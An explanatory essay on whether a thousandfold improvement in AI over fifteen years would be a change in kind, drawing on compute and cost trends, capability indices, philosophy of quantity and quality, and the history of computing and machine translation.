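# Would a thousandfold improvement in AI over fifteen years bring a qualitative change?

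## What does a thousandfold improvement in AI over fifteen years mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that require thought when people do them, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. The leading systems today are large language models, which learn to predict text from very large amounts of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These systems have improved quickly, and much of the improvement has accompanied growth in computation, data and spending. People therefore often describe future progress as a multiple, such as a thousandfold improvement in fifteen years. The question is whether such an improvement would change anything in kind or only give the world more of what it already has.

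A "thousandfold" improvement in AI has no definite meaning until someone specifies which quantity grows, though people on both sides of the debate tend to talk as if it did. Some argue that the gain would be large but leave AI the same sort of thing, just as a pocket calculator that runs a thousand times faster still only does sums. Others point out that developers have repeatedly taken much the same design, made it larger, trained it on more text and found that it could do things the smaller version could not, although nobody had set out to build those abilities in.

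### The arithmetic

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Over fifteen years, that means one doubling every eighteen months, or growth of about 58% a year.

Many people know the eighteen-month figure as Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, gave two other figures. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, he observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to 24 months. Over fifteen years, doubling every 12 months gives a factor of about 33,000, and doubling every 24 months gives about 180.

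Large factors are unwieldy, so researchers often count in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude. Steady growth adds the same number each year, so three in fifteen years is 0.2 a year. The number of years any other steady trend takes to reach a thousandfold gain is three divided by the orders of magnitude it adds each year.

### What is growing, and how fast

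Researchers measure both the inputs to AI and its outputs. The input they watch most closely is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. Other inputs include data and money. Output measures include loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, that researchers use to compare models.

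A thousandfold increase is easy to define for inputs, such as the number of operations, but hard to define for most outputs. A benchmark score stops at 100%, so a model that gets half the questions right can at most double its score. The ratio between two models' scores also depends on the test. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 92% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and about 1% of those in a mock version of a hard American mathematics contest. GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 87% of the contest problems, about 87 times GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, even a perfect score would be less than 1.1 times GPT-4's.

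Input growth is easier to tabulate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics that the research group updated in November 2026, has three rates that bear on the question:

- AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.
- The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.
- The training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced at any given time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020.

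AI is also becoming more efficient. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, put it at around 10-fold a year in February 2026, counting better training data as well as better algorithms. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of getting a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year.

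| Quantity | Factor per year | Time to a thousandfold | Factor if it lasted fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace in the question | 1.58 | 15 years | 1,000 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | about 17 years | about 400 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 | 7.5 years | about 930,000 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 | 4.3 years | about 30 billion |
| Algorithmic progress (best guess) | 10 | 3 years | 10<sup>15</sup> |
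| Fall in the cost of a given benchmark score | 13 | 2.7 years | about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

Chip performance per dollar is the slowest-improving item in the table, and the only one that moves at about the pace in the question, a doubling every eighteen months. Even that trend is uneven. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

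Training compute for notable AI systems once grew at nearly that speed. Human Progress' *Training Computation of Notable AI Has Doubled Every Six Months* reports that it doubled about every 21 months before about 2010, or a thousandfold in a little over 17 years. Since then it has doubled about every six months. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 million times as much training computation as AlexNet, a breakthrough computer vision system built 11 years earlier, in 2012. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models alone has grown around 10,000-fold since 2020. Training compute has therefore already increased a thousandfold more than once, and the effects can be examined.

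The last column of the table extends current trends arithmetically and is not a forecast. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold gain in chips, that gives about 5.2, so higher spending accounts for most of the 5-fold growth in training compute. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $145 trillion in fifteen years, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Training runs are also limited by the number of chips that exist, and training compute has been growing faster than the supply of new chips. Growth in that supply has slowed from roughly 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. Still, at 5-fold a year, training compute would grow a thousandfold in a little over four years, and Epoch AI expects the scale-up to continue through 2030.

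The estimate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than the hardware figures. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so a thousandfold gain could take from less than two years to ten. Researchers often multiply this gain by the growth in training compute to get the growth in effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same results with the old methods. If compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 10-fold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and passes a thousandfold in under two years. If methods improve only 2-fold a year, the low end of Ho's interval, it takes three years.

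The cost figure rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A model that OpenAI released at the end of January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, the same company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. A thousandfold improvement over fifteen years requires only about a doubling in that time. Roodman and Bye chose a striking example, however. Prices fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for mathematics (16- to 19-fold), and for any given level of performance the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Even at 3.23-fold a year, a thousandfold drop takes about six years. This rate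 measures how quickly AI gets cheaper at things it could already do, which can change who uses it and for what, but is not a gain in ability.

### Why "a thousand times more intelligent" has no agreed meaning

Most people probably mean instead that AI itself will be a thousand times better, or more intelligent. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected to that way of talking in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly wrote that many technical people draw intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels, running from small animals through geniuses to future machines. But nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla correctly on such a line. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. On this account, intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" doesn't refer to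 a position on any scale.

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that comparisons can still be meaningful. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every major-league center fielder is better than Felten at all of them. Similarly, one mind could surpass another in every dimension of intelligence.

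I think most readers would grant that Felten is right about that, but the reply shows only how one system could be more intelligent than another. It doesn't let us say how many times more intelligent, because a player who runs twice as fast as another may throw only a third farther, and there is no fixed way to combine the two.

The nearest thing to a single scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. It exists because single benchmarks wear out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that tests meant to last for years now reach their ceiling in months. The index links easy tests to hard ones through the models that have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the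 method, which assumes that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers found the values that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

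The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, a ratio of 1.15. Subtracting 129.98 from every value would give the two models 0.02 and 20.02 points, which would make GPT-5 seem a thousand times as capable. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Only differences are meaningful on such a scale, so progress on the index is measured in points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI found that models without that feature gained 6 points a year.

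Kelly's objection applies to the index too, though less strongly than to animals. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows Fable ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. Still, AI models can be roughly ranked on a single scale, since Ho and colleagues found that one number per model accounts for about 70 to 80% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with plenty of data.

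The same work gives a rough estimate of how much a thousandfold increase in training compute raises capability. On the paper's original scale, before Epoch AI rescaled it, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. With methods held fixed, a thousandfold increase adds about 1.16 units, slightly more than the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The slope comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and taking each family separately gives 0.8 to 1.4 units. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Kelly something similar in 2017, saying that AI advances by levels and that each further level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly took this as a concession that only the inputs were growing exponentially.

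One output measure that does grow that way is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Time has a true zero, so a thousandfold increase is meaningful here. It would take a model from one-hour tasks to thousand-hour tasks, about half a year of full-time work. Ho and colleagues found that each unit of capability goes with a roughly 40-fold longer time horizon. By that conversion, the 1.16 units from a thousandfold increase in compute would lengthen the time horizon about 70-fold. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 ECI points went with one doubling of the time horizon when the index began. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which implies a gain of 50 points. At 14 points a year, that would take about three and a half years, provided the rule still holds for tasks far longer than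 those it was based on.

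## What makes a change qualitative?

A change is qualitative when people can do something they could not do before, or organise things differently, rather than only doing the same things faster or more often. A higher capability score or a longer time horizon does not by itself show such a change. Philosophers and scientists have argued for two centuries about how a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind. The best-known texts give good examples, but none gives a figure for how large the increase must be.

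### From quantity to quality

The German philosopher Hegel, writing in the early nineteenth century, used the word "measure" in *Science of Logic* for an amount that is part of what makes a thing what it is. He argued that a thing can grow or shrink within some range and remain the same sort of thing, but that at a certain point its quality changes. The new thing has its own range, which ends at another such point. Hegel called the series of points a nodal line.

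Hegel also held that one quality changes into the next in a leap. *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997) quotes the example of cooling water, which hardens all at once rather than first thickening into a paste. Water that stands undisturbed can stay liquid at freezing point until a slight knock turns it solid. In *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, McTaggart (1910) judged the whole treatment of measure invalid, arguing that Hegel had no right to the concept it starts from. That objection concerns how Hegel derived the idea and does not affect the example of freezing water.

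Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wanted a law of nature instead of a law of thought. In *Dialectics of Nature*, he wrote that a body can change in quality only through the addition or subtraction of matter or energy. For example, heat turns water into steam, and a lamp wire glows only above a minimum current. Engels liked the examples from chemistry best. Two oxygen atoms make a molecule of ordinary oxygen, while three make ozone, which smells and reacts differently. Laughing gas becomes a crystalline solid if its molecules have five times as much oxygen.

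Engels wrote that the change happens "in a manner exactly fixed for each individual case". The factor is one and a half for ozone and five for the nitrogen compound. The threshold can change even for a single substance, since water's boiling point depends on pressure. Engels's law also makes added matter or energy necessary for a new quality but not sufficient, as when water heated from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius stays liquid.

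Size sometimes matters indirectly, by making new arrangements of the parts possible. Engels noted that the atoms of the smallest hydrocarbons fit together in only one way, but that four carbon atoms allow two arrangements, and so two different substances with the same formula. The number of possible arrangements rises quickly as carbon atoms are added, and the arrangement determines which substance results.

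The physicist Philip Anderson made a more careful case in the 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could therefore work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. One example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, ten times as many, and never does this. It keeps the left- or right-handed form in which a living thing made it. Quantum mechanics governs both molecules, but a chemist who studies sugar can ignore the flipping.

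Half a century later the idea was widely known, and in *Fifty years of ‘More is different’* (2022) eight scientists described the most interesting phenomena of this kind in their own fields. But Anderson's claim is about what people can deduce from the basic laws, and it gives no general number of parts that a system needs before it changes qualitatively. Physicists have not found one since. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to computer science, treats the number of parts needed as a subtle question. A large enough grain of gold is shiny, though a single atom is not, and niobium superconducts in bulk but not as a few atoms.

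Anderson closed with an exchange between the novelists F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway. Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from other people, and Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money.

### How large a factor does it take?

Two people have proposed rules that give a specific factor of improvement. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, spoke at a symposium on computers in Denver in December 1961 and gave The New York Times an interview afterwards. According to Stuff Nobody Cares About's *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects*, Hamming held that a tenfold change in a technology produces fundamentally new effects. Computers had already improved by well over tenfold in both speed and cost.

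The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall wrote that nobody has yet seen a case in which a factor of a trillion made no qualitative difference. Kelly quotes him in *Zillionics*, a post on the blog The Technium. A trillion is far larger than a thousand. An elephant weighs about a trillion times as much as a dust mite, and the moon is about a trillion times as far away as a business card is thick.

A thousandfold improvement is three orders of magnitude, much closer to Hamming's one than to Hall's twelve. If Hamming is right, it should bring fundamentally new effects three times over. Hall's rule implies nothing about a thousandfold gain, and a trillionfold gain would take sixty years at a doubling every eighteen months.

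Exceptions to Hamming's rule are easy to find. A wristwatch that drifts by a tenth of a second a month is ten times as accurate as one that drifts by a second, but the difference doesn't matter in its owner's daily life. In other cases, much less than a tenfold change is enough to make a qualitative difference. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, gives the example of a highway that 10,000 cars might cross easily in fifteen minutes, while 20,000 at once would create a jam and take over an hour.

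Exceptions to Hall's rule are harder to find, but encryption provides one. An encryption key is a string of bits, each of them a zero or a one, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Ten extra bits multiply the number by 1,024, and forty multiply it by about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a billion keys a second would need these times to get through them all:

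| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37 years |
| 128 bits | about 10<sup>22</sup> years |
| 138 bits | about 10<sup>25</sup> years |
| 168 bits | about 10<sup>34</sup> years |

For someone with this computer, a thousandfold increase from 50 bits to 60 turns a secret that lasts two weeks into one that lasts most of a working life. A thousandfold increase from 128 bits to 138 makes no difference, and neither does a trillionfold increase from 128 to 168, because they have no hope of breaking even 128 bits. Hall might answer that two things a trillion times apart are bound to differ in some other property. That is probably true, since there are so many properties to choose from, but then the rule doesn't guarantee that the property someone cares about will change.

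The same thing happens with physical quantities. Gold is a solid, shiny metal at 1.3 degrees above absolute zero. It is still solid and shiny at 1,300 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature a thousand times as high, but raising the temperature another 3% melts it.

So no universal factor can exist, because the effect of any factor depends on the starting point. If a quantity starts at *x* and grows by a factor *k*, it crosses a threshold *T* only when

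$$x < T \le kx, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad 0 < \log_{10}(T/x) \le \log_{10} k$$

A thousandfold gain crosses every threshold up to 1,000 times the starting level and none above that. A gain of 1% is enough if the starting level is just below the threshold, but any gain, however large, falls short if the starting level is too low.

On this view, the two rules are guesses about how far apart thresholds lie. Hamming's rule holds for a technology if every tenfold improvement crosses at least one threshold, and Hall's holds if every trillionfold improvement does. Either rule could hold for some technologies and not others. Thresholds can also move, as the boiling point of water does when the pressure changes. In AI, algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to reach a threshold.

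### Why a change in kind need not be sudden

Hegel's leap and Engels's boiling water both suggest that a change in kind happens suddenly. But Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether sudden or gradual, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones.

Uranium is one of his sharp cases. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which either escape or split other atoms. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so the average number of further splits that each split causes rises smoothly with the lump's size. Each round multiplies the reaction by this average, so the reaction dies out if the average is even slightly below 1 and runs away if it is slightly above. After 1,000 rounds, an average of 0.99 shrinks the reaction to about one 23,000th of its original size, while an average of 1.01 makes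 it grow about 21,000-fold.

The division of labour is an example of a gradual qualitative change. In a small population almost everyone has to farm or hunt, while a larger and denser one can feed people who do neither, such as smiths, teachers and eventually dentists. A city differs from a camp of hunters in more than size, even though no single birth turns one into the other.

McKenzie calls a property emergent if a whole has it but its parts do not, whereas Steinhardt compares a large system with a small one. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) also requires the new property to have a simpler description, one that replaces the many details of the parts with a few variables.

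McKenzie argues that a liquid and a gas differ only in quantity, because one can become the other along a path where every property changes smoothly. This makes boiling an awkward example of a change in kind. At ordinary pressure water boils abruptly, and its density falls about 1,600-fold. But an engineer could also turn water into steam without boiling it, by raising the pressure above about 220 atmospheres, heating the water past 374 degrees Celsius and then lowering the pressure. By this standard, a change in density of more than a thousandfold is not a change in kind. Someone who builds steam engines would disagree, because the engine depends on that expansion to work.

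Hegel's example of freezing holds up better. Ice has a regular crystal structure that liquid water lacks, and physicists know of no smooth path between the two. But McKenzie also lists materials that become something new without a jump, such as glass. Molten glass stiffens gradually as it cools, passing through the pasty stage that Hegel said water skips, until it is solid. Language models could likewise gain new abilities either gradually or in jumps.

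### Why the lack of a sharp line does not matter

A doubling every eighteen months amounts to a gain of about 0.13% a day. Nobody could point to the one day, out of about 5,500 in fifteen years, on which AI became a different sort of thing. It doesn't follow that all those days together make no qualitative difference, though someone might object that it does.

This form of argument is called the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain cannot make the difference. So two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't either.

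The argument works just as well in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain is a heap too. Anyone who uses this reasoning to show that AI will never change in kind therefore has to accept that it could equally show that AI already has.

Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Some hold that there is a largest number of grains that fails to make a heap, but that nobody can find out what it is. Most think that in the middle of the range there is no fact about whether the grains make a heap. One version of that view, supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true under every acceptable way of drawing the line. On all of these accounts, a million grains make a heap and one grain does not. The paradox depends on this difference, because it arises only for a word that applies at one end of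 the series and not at the other. Anyone who denied the difference would have to conclude that words such as "heap" are incoherent or apply to nothing, and the same would then follow for "tall", "old" and "bald".

Hegel also discussed the heap, along with the related puzzle about pulling hairs from a head one at a time. Someone who says at each step that one hair makes no difference forgets that the hairs add up until the head is bald, just as small payments add up until a fortune is spent.

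Supervaluationism also suggests a practical way to handle the word "qualitative". People can draw the line in several reasonable places and see whether the answer changes, instead of looking for the one correct line.

### Four tests

Home internet connections are a convenient test case because they became about a thousand times faster. A telephone modem of the late 1990s received at most 56 kilobits a second. A little under twenty years later, connections of about 56 megabits a second were ordinary in many rich countries.

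One test is whether a task goes from impossible to possible. High-definition video takes about 5 megabits a second, roughly 90 times what the modem could carry. Each second of a football match would have taken a minute and a half to arrive, so nobody could have watched the match live in that quality over the modem. The faster connection made live viewing possible, which required much less than a thousandfold increase in speed.

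Another test is whether a use that was already possible but impractical becomes normal. A two-hour film of the same quality is about 4.5 gigabytes. A modem owner could have downloaded one by tying up the telephone line for a week, but hardly anyone would have thought it worth doing. At 56 megabits a second the download takes eleven minutes, and watching a downloaded film became an ordinary way to spend an evening.

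People may then reorganise their work around the new ability. Partly because of faster connections, video rental shops closed and many office workers began to hold their meetings from home. Such changes usually come late, because people first have to find out what the new thing is good for and then change their habits, contracts and buildings. Hamming likewise said in 1961 that the new effects of computers had come "only gradually".

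The remaining test is whether extending the old trend stops giving accurate predictions. American DVD sales climbed in the early 2000s, but extending that curve for another ten years would have given a badly wrong forecast. Sales peaked and then collapsed as viewers moved to internet video, while connection speeds kept rising. Applying this test therefore requires naming the trend, since the trend in an input can continue after the trend in something that depends on it has broken. Steinhardt thinks such breaks are a serious problem for people who forecast AI by extending trends, though he adds that empirical findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the range in which researchers made them.

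A change can pass one of these tests and fail another. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried paying passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, which no earlier airliner on the route could do. But supersonic travel never became normal. Tickets were very expensive, only two airlines kept the aircraft in regular service, and few people changed how they lived or worked because of it. After Concorde's last flights in 2003, nearly everyone went on crossing the ocean as they had before.

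People who disagree about whether AI will change in kind may have different tests in mind. The 725-fold price drop that Roodman and Bye reported fails the test of possibility, but it cut the bill from about $300,000 to about $400 for someone who needs a million answers to PhD-level science questions.

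## What have past increases in computing power and brain size changed?

Computing is the closest precedent for a thousandfold improvement in AI, because computers have improved that much several times over. The economist William Nordhaus measured the gains in *The Progress of Computing* (2002) by comparing 187 devices, from nineteenth-century adding machines to the personal computers of his day, with one another and with clerks who worked by hand.

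Nordhaus defined a unit of computer power as the ability to add twenty nine-digit numbers in one second. The earliest machines did little except add, so he rated them by how fast they added. For machines from about 1940 to 1975, he used formulas that also accounted for memory and other operations. For later machines, he used benchmark programs for tasks such as playing chess and recognising faces. He then linked the scales.

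By this measure, computing became about a trillion times cheaper relative to other goods between 1900 and 2002, and about five trillion times cheaper relative to wages. Nearly all of the gain came after 1940. Mechanical calculators were perhaps ten times as good as a skilled clerk, but from 1940 to 2002 computing improved by close to 50% a year, or a thousandfold every 17 years. This is slightly slower than doubling every eighteen months.

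Nordhaus's figures for typical machines, in 1996 dollars, are as follows:

| Year | Speed (units of computer power) | Price of the machine | Gain in computing per dollar since 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.34 | $6,000 | 1 |
| 1950 | 1,600 | $2 million | 110 |
| 1960 | 18,500 | $1.3 million | 1,700 |
| 1970 | 1.4 million | $790,000 | 160,000 |
| 1980 | 500,000 | $41,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1990 | 10 million | $5,800 | 215 million |
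| 2000 | 1.6 billion | $2,100 | 73 billion |

Interpolating between the rows gives three complete thousandfold gains, in roughly 1940–1958, 1958–1979 and 1979–1993.

### What each thousandfold brought

Between 1940 and 1958, greater computing power mainly changed what people could calculate at all. Richard Hamming, who held that a tenfold change brings fundamentally new effects, worked on the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos. Nobody could test a bomb on a small scale, because a lump of material either reaches critical mass or does not. Hamming (1997) recalls in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* that the designers simulated their proposals on IBM accounting machines. The multiplying machines took two or three seconds for each multiplication. By the middle or late 1950s, Bell Telephone Laboratories had electronic computers and was doing about one experiment in ten by simulation. Hamming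 told its executives that the share would reach nine in ten before he left, but they did not believe him. He later estimated it at 90 to 99%.

These gains made new tasks possible, but computing was still far from routine when a machine cost more than a million dollars. That changed between 1958 and 1979, when airlines began to take bookings by computer and large firms began to run their payrolls on one. By the end of the 1970s, pocket calculators had also almost entirely replaced the slide rules that engineers carried on their belts in the 1930s and 1940s. A slide rule manufacturer who forecast sales by extending the earlier figures would have been badly wrong.

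Part of the improvement in those years came from lower prices rather than faster machines. The machine that Nordhaus treats as typical of 1980, a small one with a microprocessor, was almost two-thirds slower than its 1970 counterpart but cost 95% less. A small business or a family could now own one, though it could do nothing that the older machine could not.

Between 1979 and 1993 the personal computer reached most offices, and people reorganised their work around it. Managers began to type their own letters, and firms closed their typing pools. Faster machines made more new things possible in the 1990s. The typical computer of 1990 was too slow to decode an MP3 music file as fast as the music played, but the typical computer of 2000 was about 150 times as fast and could do it in the background. Decoding music also consists of sums, but they are useless to a listener unless the computer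 finishes them in time. This is a problem for the argument that a faster calculator still only does sums.

The computing gains of the 1940s are weaker evidence than the later ones of what an increase in quantity can do by itself, because they came with a new design. Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator of the 1880s could only count, whereas the electronic computers that followed the ENIAC of 1946 could store a program and so switch from one job to another. For the later gains, Nordhaus notes that computing had kept the same basic design for four decades while its cost collapsed.

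Some new uses needed much less than a thousandfold gain. American law requires a census every ten years, and by the 1880s counting took so long that clerks would not have finished the 1890 census before the next one began. Hollerith's tabulator read about one card every two seconds, which was fast enough because the old method was already close to finishing within ten years.

### Why eighteen computers looked like enough

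In the early 1950s, IBM told a meeting that it planned to make eighteen copies of the 701, its first electronic computer for sale to scientists and engineers. Hamming was in the audience, and he and a group of colleagues agreed afterwards that eighteen machines would saturate the market for many years.

Early estimates suggested that a few computers could meet the demand for calculation. By Hamming's figures, a person with a desk calculator did one operation every 20 seconds, while an IBM 701 computer did about 1,000 a second. Each 701 could do the work of 20,000 people, and eighteen could do the work of 360,000. In 1946 Bell Laboratories, one of the largest research organisations in the world, had needed only four groups of about six to ten women to do its calculations.

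Hamming's explanation was that the group had considered only the kinds of calculation people were already doing. Nobody asks 20,000 clerks to simulate a missile's flight hundreds of times with small design changes, so existing demand included no such work. He also observed that a machine rarely makes exactly the product people made by hand. Companies that mechanised their accounts had to change the accounting system, and factories that mechanised assembly switched from screws and bolts to rivets and welds.

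People could easily make the same mistake about AI by listing its current uses and asking how much more of each they would want. But Hamming told the story because new uses did turn up in that case, so it doesn't show that they always do.

### An idea that waited forty years

People had the idea of statistical machine translation long before they had the computers for it. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested using statistics and code-breaking methods to translate between languages. He treated a Chinese book as an English book written in a "Chinese code". Hutchins (1999) writes that researchers very soon recognised a fallacy in this proposal, since translating a text is not the same as deciphering it. They dropped the statistical approach and turned to other methods.

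A group at IBM took it up again in the 1980s. To translate a French sentence *f*, the computer looks for the English sentence *e* that maximises

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

*P(e)* is the probability of the sentence *e* in ordinary English, which the computer estimates from a large amount of English text. *P(f | e)* is the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*, which the computer estimates from sentences that people have already translated. If *maison* often appears opposite sentences that contain "house" and seldom elsewhere, the program raises the probability that one word translates the other. Nobody has to write rules of grammar, but the method needs millions of sentences and a computer that can go through them repeatedly.

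When Brown (1988) described the statistical approach to translation, the group had no translated sentences to show. Two years later, Brown (1990) reported preliminary results and argued that weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text had been the real obstacles in 1949, rather than the theoretical objections. Computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950, so a job that took a day in 1990 would have taken about 270 years on a 1950 machine. By 1993, as *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* notes, a well-equipped workstation was enough for the work.

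Storage mattered as much as speed. The IBM group trained its system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. The collection contained 2.87 million sentences. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Sharman (1990) estimated that storage and computing power had each grown by five or six orders of magnitude since Weaver's time.

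A thousandfold gain would probably not have been enough for statistical translation. Nordhaus's figures imply that computing per dollar grew a thousandfold between 1950 and about 1969. Going by speed alone, a job that took a day in 1990 would have taken more than three months in 1969, on a machine that cost more than half a million dollars. Statistical translation had got nowhere by then, but anyone who expected that to continue for the next twenty years would have been wrong.

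Faster machines alone were not enough to translate by computer. Brown and colleagues at IBM also borrowed techniques that had already worked in speech recognition, and they needed the parliamentary record in machine-readable form. They were reviving an approach that had failed earlier, so they had an interest in blaming that failure on hardware. Still, their method required enormous counts of words, which no one could have produced in 1950.

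### Why the gains were slow to reach the economy

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour of work grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, even though computing per dollar improved more than 10,000-fold in the later period.

One reason is that cheaper calculation can save a firm no more than it was spending on calculation. If calculation is 1% of its costs, making it free saves 1%, and a further thousandfold improvement saves nothing more. Larger gains have to come from new uses and new ways of working, which Hamming's colleagues left out and which firms take years to find.

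Growth in US output per hour rose to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, and many economists attributed much of the increase to computers. Growth then slowed again. Nine years of faster growth left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. That is a lot of money in an economy of that size, but a small effect for such a large improvement in computing.

The statistics may have missed some of the benefit. Nordhaus found that the official price index for computers fell by 12% a year from 1970 to 2002, while his own measure fell by 35%. Over those 32 years, computers became about 60 times cheaper by the official index and about a million times cheaper by his. The two are not fully comparable, because the official index includes printers and other equipment that improved more slowly. His measure may also overstate the improvement in 1990s machines, since the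 programs most people used, such as word processors, seem to have sped up less than the scientific benchmarks. But price indexes can also understate progress, because they can't capture the gain from tasks that were once impossible. Nobody in 1900 could download a web page at any price, so no index can measure how much cheaper it has become.

Computing is also a biased example. People study it because it changed so much, and they pay less attention to large gains that mattered to few people. For example, the intensity of the brightest light that people can make grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years from the 1940s, or a thousandfold about every eleven years. Physicists made good use of this growth, but most other people would struggle to name anything that a particular thousandfold increase changed for them.

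AI was a disappointment for decades. Hamming wrote in 1997 that almost all the leaders in AI had made long-term predictions that failed, and he did not expect them to come true within his students' lifetimes. In the rest of computing, he said, long-term predictions had usually been too cautious. By his figures, the fastest single-processor computers became a million times faster between the IBM 701 and 1990. That is two successive thousandfold gains, and they did not deliver what the AI researchers had promised. Much of it has arrived since, after further gains in hardware and a change of methods.

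### How often does technology jump?

One way to reduce the bias is to examine many technologies instead of just the famous ones. The research group AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps (Grace 2020). It counted a jump as large if a single event brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly qualified, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and an Egyptian pyramid.

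The average trend had a large jump only about once in a thousand years, which gives a chance of about 1.5% in any fifteen-year period, but the ten large jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in an average trend. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked many of the trends suspecting that they contained a jump. However, nine of the ten jumps happened after 1800, and some of the trends go back thousands of years, so the chance of a jump in modern times may be higher than the long-run average.

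Trends in AI were smooth in the cases the group examined. Chess programs improved steadily, and AlexNet, though influential, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition.

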